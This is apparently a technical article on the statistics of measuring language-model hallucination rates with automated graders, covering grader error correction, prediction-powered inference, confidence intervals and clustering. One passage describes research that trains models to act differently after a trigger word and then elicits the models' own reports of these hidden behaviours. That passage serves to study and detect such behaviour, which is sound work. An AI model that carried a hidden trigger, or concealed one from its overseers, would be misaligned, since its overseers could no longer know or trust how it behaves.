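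Human labeling errors limit measured agreement. If a person labels 5% of answers wrongly, a perfect grader will agree with that person only 95% of the time. When hallucinations are rare, these errors make up a larger share of the answers labeled as hallucinations. Among 1,000 answers with 50 hallucinations, that person would on average catch 47.5 and wrongly flag another 47.5, so half of the answers flagged in the reference labels would not be hallucinations.

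More labellers help only if they can find the right answer. People who check an obscure claim from memory may all accept the same plausible falsehood, whereas a grader with web access may find the source that refutes it. In OpenAI's check of its GPT-5 grader, the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. A fair procedure is to give the labellers the same sources as the grader and have them work independently. An expert who doesn't know which label came from whom then reviews every disagreement, whether among the labellers or between them and the grader. Some of the cases on which everyone agreed also need checking, because shared errors don't show up as disagreements.

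### Do panels of graders help?

A panel of graders can be much more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they are all wrong on the same answers.

Real graders fall in between. In the cardiology audit, the second grader refuted fewer than 4% of the claims that the first had accepted, but 48% of those that the first had apparently refuted by mistake. Counting only claims that both graders refuted would raise the share of real hallucinations among the flagged claims from 47% to 61%, but would lose 50 of the 284 real ones. Counting claims that either grader refuted would catch more hallucinations but also produce more false alarms.

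The second grader also helped decide which claims people should check. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims and found errors in 3 of the 11 that the second grader disputed, compared with 2 of the other 89. Sending disputed claims to an expert is a good use of limited time, even if the panel's majority vote is no better than its best grader.

The choice of models for a panel matters more than their number. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested graders with misleading cues, such as an appeal to authority or to majority opinion, and found that a second grader from the same model family corrected only some of the resulting errors. Among graders from other families, the best checker depended on the type of cue. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families on the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

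Artificial Analysis uses panels for several of its other benchmarks, partly to reduce own-family bias. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the panel has one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only one of them grades each check, and it is the same one for every model tested. This costs about a third as much as asking all three. It spreads any family bias across the test but doesn't remove it from individual verdicts. A model from the same developer still grades about a third of the checks for an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model, but none for a DeepSeek or Qwen model.

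A panel can be tested like a single grader, by comparing its verdicts with human labels. CAREBench reports that a plain average of its three graders ranked models much as its weighted panel did, but agreed less well with people. If a panel's detection and false-alarm rates on the labelled sample are no better than its best member's, and that member treats every model family alike, the money for the panel is better spent on more human labels.

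## Can a rate be corrected for the grader's mistakes?

The strict grader in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers, which turned a true rate of 4% into a measured rate of 8.8%. Anyone who knows the grader's detection and false-alarm rates can calculate the true rate from the measured one. This calculation is easy, but it is much harder to measure the grader's error rates accurately enough and to be sure that they apply to the model under test.

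### The correction formula

Let t be the true hallucination rate, f the share of answers the grader flags, d its detection rate and a its false-alarm rate. The flagged answers are the hallucinations it catches plus the sound answers it wrongly flags:

f = d × t + a × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (f − a) / (d − a)

For the strict grader, which caught every hallucination, that is (8.8 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 4%.

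The denominator, d − a, measures how well the grader separates hallucinations from sound answers. If it is zero, the grader flags both equally often and no formula can recover the true rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a large d − a.

The formula comes from disease screening. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment.

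*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the same rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from having tested only 32 uninfected people. A second false positive among them would have pushed the estimate below zero.

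### A corrected rate and its interval

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models that grade other models. They first posted the paper in November 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method estimates d and a from a calibration sample, puts the estimates into the formula, and includes the uncertainty of all three inputs in the interval:

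variance of t = [ f(1 − f)/n + t² × d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ ] / (d − a)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the grader judged, m₁ is the number of hallucinations in the calibration sample, and m₀ is the number of sound answers in it.

Suppose a grader flags 42 of 1,000 answers, or 4.2%. In the calibration sample it caught 85 of 100 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 10 of 500 sound answers:

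- Corrected rate: (4.2 − 2) / (85 − 2) = 2.7%
- Standard error: 1.07 percentage points
- 95% confidence interval: 0.6% to 4.7%

The uncorrected interval, 3.0% to 5.4%, is narrower only because it is calculated as if every flagged answer contained a hallucination and every accepted answer contained none.

Simple intervals like this one can be unreliable. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the main test. In this example, the adjusted interval is 0.5% to 4.8%.

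A simulation tested the adjusted interval with 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration labels, using a grader that wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted 30% of incorrect ones. Across 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 accuracy levels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. At most accuracy levels, the uncorrected intervals almost never contained it.

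When hallucinations are rare, the correction depends mainly on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Corrected hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 3% | 1.5% |
| 4.2% | 0% |

Ten false alarms in the calibration sample's 500 sound answers are compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% to 3.2%, so the true rate could be 1% or 3%. The detection rate affects the corrected rate much less. The corrected rate would be 3.0% if the detection rate were 75% instead of 85%, and 2.4% if it were 95%.

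A reader can make a table like this for any published rate, even if the tester didn't measure the grader's error rates. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values when there are no calibration data, and excluding combinations that couldn't have produced the observed result. Here, a false-alarm rate well above 4.2% is implausible because it would have produced more flags than the grader raised.

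### When human labels alone do better

In the example, 47% of the variance comes from the 500 sound answers, 1% from the 100 hallucinations and the rest from the 1,000 graded answers. Grading more answers would reduce only the last part, so even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 1.5 points either way, compared with 2.1 now.

Lee and colleagues therefore divide the labels unevenly. They start with a small pilot sample, such as ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates, and then use this rule:

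m₁ ≈ m₀ × f/(1 − f) × √((1 − d)/a)

With 600 labels, it recommends about 536 sound answers and 64 hallucinations. This split gives almost the same margin as the example's 500 and 100, but an even split of 300 each would widen the margin to 2.4 points.

The rule doesn't help a tester find the hallucinations. At a true rate of 2.7%, a random sample would need almost 3,800 answers to include 100 of them. A tester with a smaller budget would have to collect hallucinations from harder questions or another model, where the grader's detection rate may differ.

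People could instead label 600 random answers and ignore the grader. At a true rate of 2.7%, the margin of error would be 1.3 percentage points, smaller than the corrected rate's margin would be even with unlimited graded answers. In this example, the correction isn't worth making unless the calibration labels already exist.

Lee and colleagues work out when it is worth it. Suppose the grader judges a share q of both hallucinations and sound answers correctly, and the tester can grade unlimited answers and has many labels. The corrected rate then has a smaller variance than the same number of human labels used directly if:

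t(1 − t) > q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

The grader needs to be right about 85% of the time when the hallucination rate is 50%, and about 97.6% of the time when it is 2.7%. The required accuracy is higher when hallucinations are rare because human labels are already quite precise then, and even a few false alarms can outnumber the real errors.

Lee and colleagues report on their conference poster that none of the graders they evaluated had reached this level, although stronger ones came closer. The graders' task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Matching a name against an answer key is easier, so some graders may already be good enough for a test like SimpleQA.

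### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative doesn't need separate detection and false-alarm rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for combining a small set of trusted measurements with many machine predictions, in fields such as astronomy and ecology. For a hallucination rate, it has four steps:

1. The grader judges a large set of a model's answers.
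2. People label a separate random sample of answers from the same model to the same kind of questions, and the grader judges those as well.
3. The tester subtracts the human hallucination rate in the small sample from the grader's rate in that sample. The difference is the grader's average error.
4. The tester subtracts that error from the grader's rate in the large set.

Suppose people label 600 random answers and find 16 hallucinations. The grader flags 14 of those 16 and 12 sound answers, 26 in total, so it overstates the rate by 10 in 600, or 1.7 percentage points. If it flags 4.2% of the 1,000 answers in the large set, the corrected estimate is 4.2 − 1.7 = 2.5%.

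This basic version trusts the grader as much as possible. A refined version, known as PPI++, gives it a weight w:

estimate = human rate in the sample + w × (grader's rate in the large set − grader's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic version, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains that any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, even with a biased grader, and that a suitable weight makes the variance no larger than with human labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.34:

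| Method, with the same 600 random labels | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.7% | ±1.3 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | 2.5% | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 2.5% | ±1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 0.34 | 2.6% | ±1.1 points |

Only the weighted version improves on the human labels, and only slightly. If the grader judged 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 and the best weight were recalculated, the weighted version's margin would fall to 0.9 points.

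The order of the three corrected estimates agrees with a general result. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large random samples, even the basic prediction-powered estimate varies less than Rogan and Gladen's, unless the grader is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, calibrating on 10% of the votes, fewer than 50 per pair. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan and Gladen's formula, 35 to 44 with the basic prediction-powered method, and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

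Those results favour PPI++, but they don't show that the graders were useful. The human votes alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide by the ordinary formula for a proportion. The graders predicted preferences poorly, and the best weight is hard to estimate from so few labels.

### What each method assumes

Prediction-powered inference assumes nothing about the grader's accuracy, but it does assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the kind of answers under test. Rogan and Gladen's formula allows the share of hallucinations to differ between the labelled answers and the answers under test, provided the grader's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both.

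The calibration sample has 100 hallucinations and 500 sound answers. The grader flagged 95 of these 600 answers, so its rate appears to be 0.8 points too low. The basic prediction-powered method would therefore raise the measured 4.2% to 5.0%, whereas Rogan and Gladen's formula lowers it to 2.7%. The prediction-powered result is wrong because one in six calibration answers is a hallucination, a much larger share than in the test, so missed hallucinations outnumber false alarms in the calibration sample.

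Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula for this reason. In their simulation, test accuracy stayed at 50% while calibration accuracy varied from 25% to 75%, and only the formula's estimate remained unbiased. However, the simulation kept the grader's error rates constant, as the formula assumes. If the extra hallucinations come from harder questions, they may be harder to detect, which would bias the formula too. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, but this helps only if the tester knows what affects the grader.

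A tester who can label a random sample of the model's own answers should make it reasonably large and use PPI++. Rogan and Gladen's formula is more useful for reusing old labels, but the tester should then label a few new answers to check whether the grader's error rates have changed.

### Sampling by the grader's verdict

People can also use their labels more efficiently by checking flagged and accepted answers separately, as the two strata of a stratified sample:

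corrected rate = share flagged × share of flags that are real + share accepted × share of accepted answers that are false

Suppose people check all 42 flagged answers and confirm 23, then check 200 of the 958 accepted ones and find one hallucination. The corrected rate is 4.2% × 23/42 + 95.8% × 1/200, or 2.8%. This takes 242 labels instead of 600, but the result depends heavily on that one missed hallucination. The estimate would be 2.3% if they had found none and 3.3% if they had found two.

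Calculating a detection rate also requires weighting the labels this way. People found 23 hallucinations that the grader had caught and one that it had missed, an unweighted detection rate of 96%. But each accepted answer they checked represents almost five, so the one miss counts as almost five and the estimated rate is 23 out of about 28, or 83%.

Kutsyk and Zieliński used this kind of correction in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026). They trained models to behave oddly under certain conditions, for instance to answer in French after a trigger word, and then asked the models to describe their own behaviour. A response counted as a hallucination if it claimed a distinctive behaviour unrelated to the real one. A language model grader classified 59% of responses as hallucinations with an existing method for eliciting these descriptions, and 29% with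 Kutsyk and Zieliński's new method.

To check this, they took 97 responses that the grader had marked as not describing the real behaviour. They sampled up to 20 from each of 12 groups, defined by the grader's category and the method, so that rare categories were included. Four people and two AI models labelled them without seeing the grader's verdict or the method, though not every person labelled every response. Kutsyk and Zieliński then weighted each group by its share of the full data:

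| Who labelled the sample | Existing method | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader, uncorrected | 59% | 29% | 2.0 |
| Three volunteers | 51% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Two AI models | 60% | 37% | 1.6 |
| All six raters | 59% | 35% | 1.7 |

The new method still has the lower rate in every row, but the improvement is smaller than it was with the grader's labels. With all six raters' labels, the existing method's rate stays at 59% while the new method's rises by six points, so the grader's errors didn't affect the two methods equally.

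The corrected figures are still rough. Some groups supplied only a few responses, and the spread between raters is not a confidence interval. The correction also leaves out responses that the grader accepted as describing the real behaviour, although a separate check found that the grader accepted too many. The evidence supports the claim that the new method reduces hallucinations, but not that it "roughly halves" them.

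### Error rates from another model

Testers could save many labels by measuring the grader's error rates on one model and using them for every other model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The grader received each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Since the correct options are known, Fiedler could compare every estimate with the true value.

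In biology, the grader Mistral Large wrongly rejected 1% of Qwen's correct responses but 25% of Gemma's. It detected 40% of Qwen's incorrect responses and 35% of Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
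| Each corrected with its own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the uncorrected scores put it well behind Qwen, and correcting both models with Qwen's error rates increased the error. Using a separate set of error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate correctly favored Gemma but overstated the difference, and its interval excludes the true value.

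Using the same error rates for both models can't repair a wrong ranking. The false-alarm rate cancels out when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves:

difference in corrected rates = difference in flagged rates / (d − a)

For any grader that is better than chance, this keeps the sign and makes the difference larger, whether it is real or not.

Fiedler's graders had no answer key and were often inaccurate, so the error rates of a grader for short factual answers will probably vary less between models. But at low hallucination rates, even a small variation matters. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 2.7% of answers, and the grader detects 85% of hallucinations from each, but its false-alarm rate is 3% for the first model and 2% for the second. It flags about 5.2% of the first model's answers and 4.2% of the second's. If both rates are corrected using the grader's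 error rates on the second model, the first model appears to hallucinate in 3.9% of its answers, 1.2 points more than the second.

A grader's error rates can also change between prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and used an automatic grader to flag unsupported claims. The grader's overall F-score on 288 responses was 0.92. But judged against labels from a second language model, it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 sound responses under one prompt and 7 of 21 under another. With so few responses, a statistical test couldn't rule out chance as the cause of the variation across the six prompts.

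A larger check on matched questions gave clearer evidence. The grader found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. With the second model's labels, the difference was 2.3 points and its interval included zero, so the grader overstated the difference by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8). Crayton also tried correcting a different comparison with separate error rates for each prompt, but with only 48 calibration responses per prompt, the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

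### Calibration samples for a comparison

Each model in a comparison therefore needs its own calibration sample, preferably with answers to the same questions. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates for each model with confidence intervals, and sharing them across models only when there is evidence that they are stable. A confidence interval for the difference between models that includes zero isn't enough evidence. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in d − a included zero, but the shared correction still gave a wrong result with high confidence.

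Showing that two false-alarm rates are close enough takes many labels. With 500 sound answers per model and a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 6,000 sound answers per model.

Having people check every flagged answer takes much less work. In the example with false-alarm rates of 3% and 2%, it takes about 94 labels for 1,000 answers from each model, and it removes the false alarms from both rates, provided the people are right. The tester then needs to estimate only how many hallucinations the grader missed. Checking 500 random accepted answers per model would measure the difference in missed hallucinations to within a percentage point, which is too imprecise to separate two models whose true rates are half a point apart.

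## How wide should the confidence interval be?

Even with a flawless grader, a hallucination rate needs a margin of error, because other questions or another run would have given a different result. The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), works well if the test found a fair number of errors and the answers are independent. Factuality tests often fail one of these conditions, and the interval is then too narrow.

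### Few errors, or none

If a tester finds 2 false answers in 100, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a rate below zero is impossible. If the tester finds no false answers, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, but a test of 100 questions can't establish that the model never makes a mistake.

The formula fails here because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is unreliable when errors are few. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, calculates it from each possible true rate instead. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate. A true rate of 7%, for example, has a standard error of about 2.55 points with 100 questions. The observed 2% is 5 points away, or 1.96 standard errors, so 7% is the upper limit. In general:

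centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is close to the rate the tester would get after adding two errors and two correct answers to the results.

| False answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 in 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 40 in 1,000 | 2.8% to 5.2% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
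| 400 in 10,000 | 3.6% to 4.4% | 3.6% to 4.4% |

The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a shortcut for tests with no errors. If none of n answers is false, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, or about 1% for 300 answers. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 answers would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and any higher rate would make that chance smaller. A two-sided interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 1.2% or 1.3% depending on the method, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

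*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the side effects of medical treatments, recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30. It also advises reviewers to consider how thorough the search for side effects was. A grader's thoroughness matters for the same reason. If a grader catches only half of all hallucinations and flags none in 300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

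### How often the usual interval misses

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measures how often different confidence intervals contain the true value. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using a bell curve to calculate the usual interval.

In one study, researchers drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the test results thousands of times and measures how much the average varies, also produced intervals that contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval came close to 95% even on small tests, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

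The 92.5% coverage is an average over all accuracies, and the usual interval does worst when errors are rare. If the true hallucination rate is 1%, about 37% of 100-question tests will contain no false answers, and each of those tests gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The usual interval therefore contains the true rate only 63% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time, which is still below its nominal level.

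Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method initially treats every true error rate as equally likely, then updates these probabilities with the test results. After x errors in n answers, the true error rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 2 errors in 100 answers, both intervals run from 0.6% to 7.0%.

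Critics of Bayesian methods object that the starting assumption is arbitrary. Few people would think a leading model is as likely to have an error rate of 90% as one of 5%. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models whose accuracies didn't match the assumption, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but the problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

Miller recommends the usual interval, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works on benchmarks with thousands of questions. They deliberately don't say how many questions are enough. For hallucination rates, the number of errors is a better guide than the number of questions, since a test with 1,000 questions and 3 errors still gives only a small sample of errors. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and does no worse on large tests, so there is little reason not to use it everywhere.

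### When the denominator depends on the model

For Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, the n in the formula has to be the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, not the size of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 57% on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is based on about 630 of the 3,000 questions, so the margin is 3.9 points either way. Using all 3,000 questions would wrongly give a margin of 1.8 points.

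The formula still holds even though the 630 would change with another set of questions. If the questions are independent, each one the model fails to answer correctly has the same chance of getting a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or an abstention, however many such questions there are.

By this definition, the rate becomes less precise as models improve. Claude 4.1 Opus, which led the original benchmark at launch, failed to answer about 3,840 of 6,000 questions correctly, and its rate had a margin of only 1.6 points. For Fable 5.2, the sampling interval runs from 53% to 61%, and rounding in the published figures adds to the uncertainty.

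Other ratios need a more general formula, which comes from the delta method. It treats the ratio as a straight line close to the observed values:

standard error = √( Σ(y − R × x)² ) / Σx

R is the observed ratio, and y and x are the amounts each question adds to the numerator and the denominator. In SimpleQA's F-score, for example, a correct answer adds 2 to the numerator, and each question adds 2 to the denominator if the model attempted it or 1 if it didn't. The F-score of 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini then has a margin of about 1.5 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that delta-method intervals also contain the true value too rarely on small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian interval for such scores.

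### Claims from the same response

A response with 20 claims usually carries less information than 20 claims from 20 different responses, because false claims tend to occur in the same response. Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the results within a cluster go together. It is 0 if one false claim makes the others in the response no more likely to be false, and 1 if the claims in each response are either all true or all false. For clusters of m claims, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

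design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Take 500 responses with 20 claims each and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 10,000 claims carry as much information as 10,000 / 2.9, or about 3,450, independent ones. If 4% of the claims are false, the margins are:

| Correlation within a response | Equivalent independent claims | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | ±0.4 points |
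| 0.1 | 3,450 | ±0.7 points |
| 0.3 | 1,490 | ±1.0 points |
| 1 | 500 | ±1.7 points |

Adding responses narrows the interval more than lengthening them. With the same correlation, 1,000 responses of 10 claims carry about as much information as 5,260 independent claims, while 100 responses of 100 claims carry only as much as about 920. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about checking an automatic grader against human labels. When the measure is 90% and the correlation is 0.1, 400 labelled texts give a margin of 4.3 points in groups of 10 and 9.3 points in groups of 50.

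The tester doesn't have to know the correlation in advance, because the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends are calculated from the results. For the claim-level rate, this is the delta-method formula with y as the number of false claims in a response and x as the number of all its claims. Suppose the overall rate is 4%, so a response with 20 claims should contain 0.8 false ones on average. If five such responses contain one false claim each, they add 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 to the formula's sum of squared differences. If one response contains all five false claims and the other four contain none, they add 4.2² + 4 × 0.8² = 20.2. The rate is the same in both cases, but the second pattern is a sign that errors cluster within responses.

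Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math questions in many languages.

| Benchmark | Ignoring clusters | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Clustering roughly triples the standard error on DROP. Variance is the square of the standard error, so DROP's questions carry only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. Clustering hardly matters on RACE-H, which is also a reading test, so a tester has to calculate the effect for each benchmark instead of applying a standard correction.

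Repeated answers to the same prompt form clusters too. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of about 407.

If clusters sit inside larger clusters, the tester should treat the largest independently chosen units as the clusters. In HalluHard, claims belong to responses, and responses belong to conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 at low effort made 1,184 claims in the legal conversations, and 46.2% of them were hallucinations. The margin of error would be 2.8 points if the claims were independent, but 4.1 points if they came from 100 conversations and had a correlation of 0.1 within each.

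### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters to be reliable. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, intervals based on these errors fell short of their nominal coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached nominal coverage at every sample size.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found the same weakness in real results. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics benchmark that produces many versions of each problem from a template by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and measured how much a small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each.

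The usual interval stayed about equally wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates reached 85% coverage with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the same method reached 53% coverage when 40 tasks came from two software projects. When all 40 came from one project, its interval never contained the true score, because one project gives no information about how much projects differ.

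Qiu corrected for the correlation by estimating it from other data, either a pilot test on separate questions or other systems' results on the same benchmark, and widening the usual interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for ordinary accuracy. It worked less well for a score that credits a model if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

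Short factual questions can also follow a rough template. A model trained on the right web pages may know most of the answers to SimpleQA's 119 questions about Colombian municipalities. Even if the correlation among scores on those questions is only 0.1 and all other questions are independent, the margin of error for the whole benchmark grows by about 15%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many AA-Omniscience questions came from each source, so readers can't make the same calculation for that benchmark.

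### More questions or more runs?

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the variance of a rate has two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

K is the number of times the tester asks each of the n questions. Adding questions reduces both parts, but asking each question more times reduces only the second.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. The model always gets 30 of them wrong, gets 20 wrong half the time, and always answers the rest correctly. Its average hallucination rate is 4%, with these margins:

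| What the rate should describe | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| The wider population of questions | ±1.2 points | ±1.1 points |
| Exactly these 1,000 questions | ±0.4 points | ±0.1 points |

A tester who treats the ten runs as 10,000 independent answers gets a margin of 0.4 points, which is about three times too narrow for the wider population and nearly three times too wide for the fixed test.

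In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. Intervals from the pooled runs were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most, because on average the models solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never.

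How much repeated runs narrow the interval depends on the benchmark. In Miller's theoretical example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the result on many questions is close to a coin toss. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More runs can cut it by at most two-thirds, which would make the interval 42% narrower.

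Zhou and colleagues found that, on their benchmark, repeating questions becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as generating an answer. A carefully checked factual question probably costs far more than that. But the gain in precision is small, and they see a better reason for two or three runs. Without repeats, a tester can't separate the two parts of the variance or calculate the interval for the fixed test.

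Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between runs and takes less compute than repeating them, but Miller advises against it. Suppose the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and half wrong every time. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce the total variance. The change can also shift the score itself. In a second example, where the chances lie between 1/3 and 1, accuracy rises from 67% to 75% even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

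### What ten repetitions of AA-Omniscience show

Jackson and colleagues justified a single run of AA-Omniscience by the small spread over ten repetitions, apparently less than half a point. Claude 4.1 Opus had a net score of 4.8 at launch, with 36% of its answers correct and about 31% wrong. Each question adds 1, 0 or −1 to the score, so with c and i as the shares of correct and incorrect answers:

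standard error = √( (c + i − (c − i)²) / n ) = √( (0.36 + 0.312 − 0.048²) / 6,000 ) = 1.06 points

The margin is therefore about 2.1 points either way, four times the reported limit on the spread between runs.

The spread between runs measures how much the score would change in a rerun on the same 6,000 questions. Its standard deviation is at most half a point, so a single run should nearly always land within a point of the long-run average. To judge whether the model gives more right than wrong answers to questions of this kind, readers need the margin of 2.1 points. The resulting interval, 2.7 to 6.9, is entirely above zero, so the model does give more right answers than wrong ones, provided the questions are independent.

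Running the test once was sensible for both purposes. Even if the runs varied by the full half-point, unlimited repetitions would narrow the second margin only from 2.1 to 1.8 points. The small spread between runs does not measure the uncertainty about how well the model answers questions in general.

Version 1.1 has half as many questions, and Artificial Analysis still runs it once. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 has a margin of 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 if the benchmark had kept 6,000 questions of the same kind. Scores for individual domains are much less certain. The six domains average 500 questions each, which would give a margin of about 6 points for a model with Fable 5.2's overall results.

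### What mixed models add

The NIST report by Keller and colleagues compares three ways to calculate intervals, using 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). None of the benchmarks measures hallucination directly, but the same statistics apply to any answers that are either right or wrong.

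The first method takes the simple average and divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. The second, which Keller and colleagues call regression-free, uses several runs per question and a different formula for each purpose. The third, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each language model is.

In a simple mixed model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. The difficulties of all possible questions follow a bell curve, and averaging over that curve gives the expected accuracy on new questions.

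On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average, the regression-free method and the mixed model gave similar accuracies but different intervals. For the fixed benchmark, the simple average's intervals were much too wide because it treated the choice of questions as random. For new questions, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three, and the mixed model's were the narrowest.

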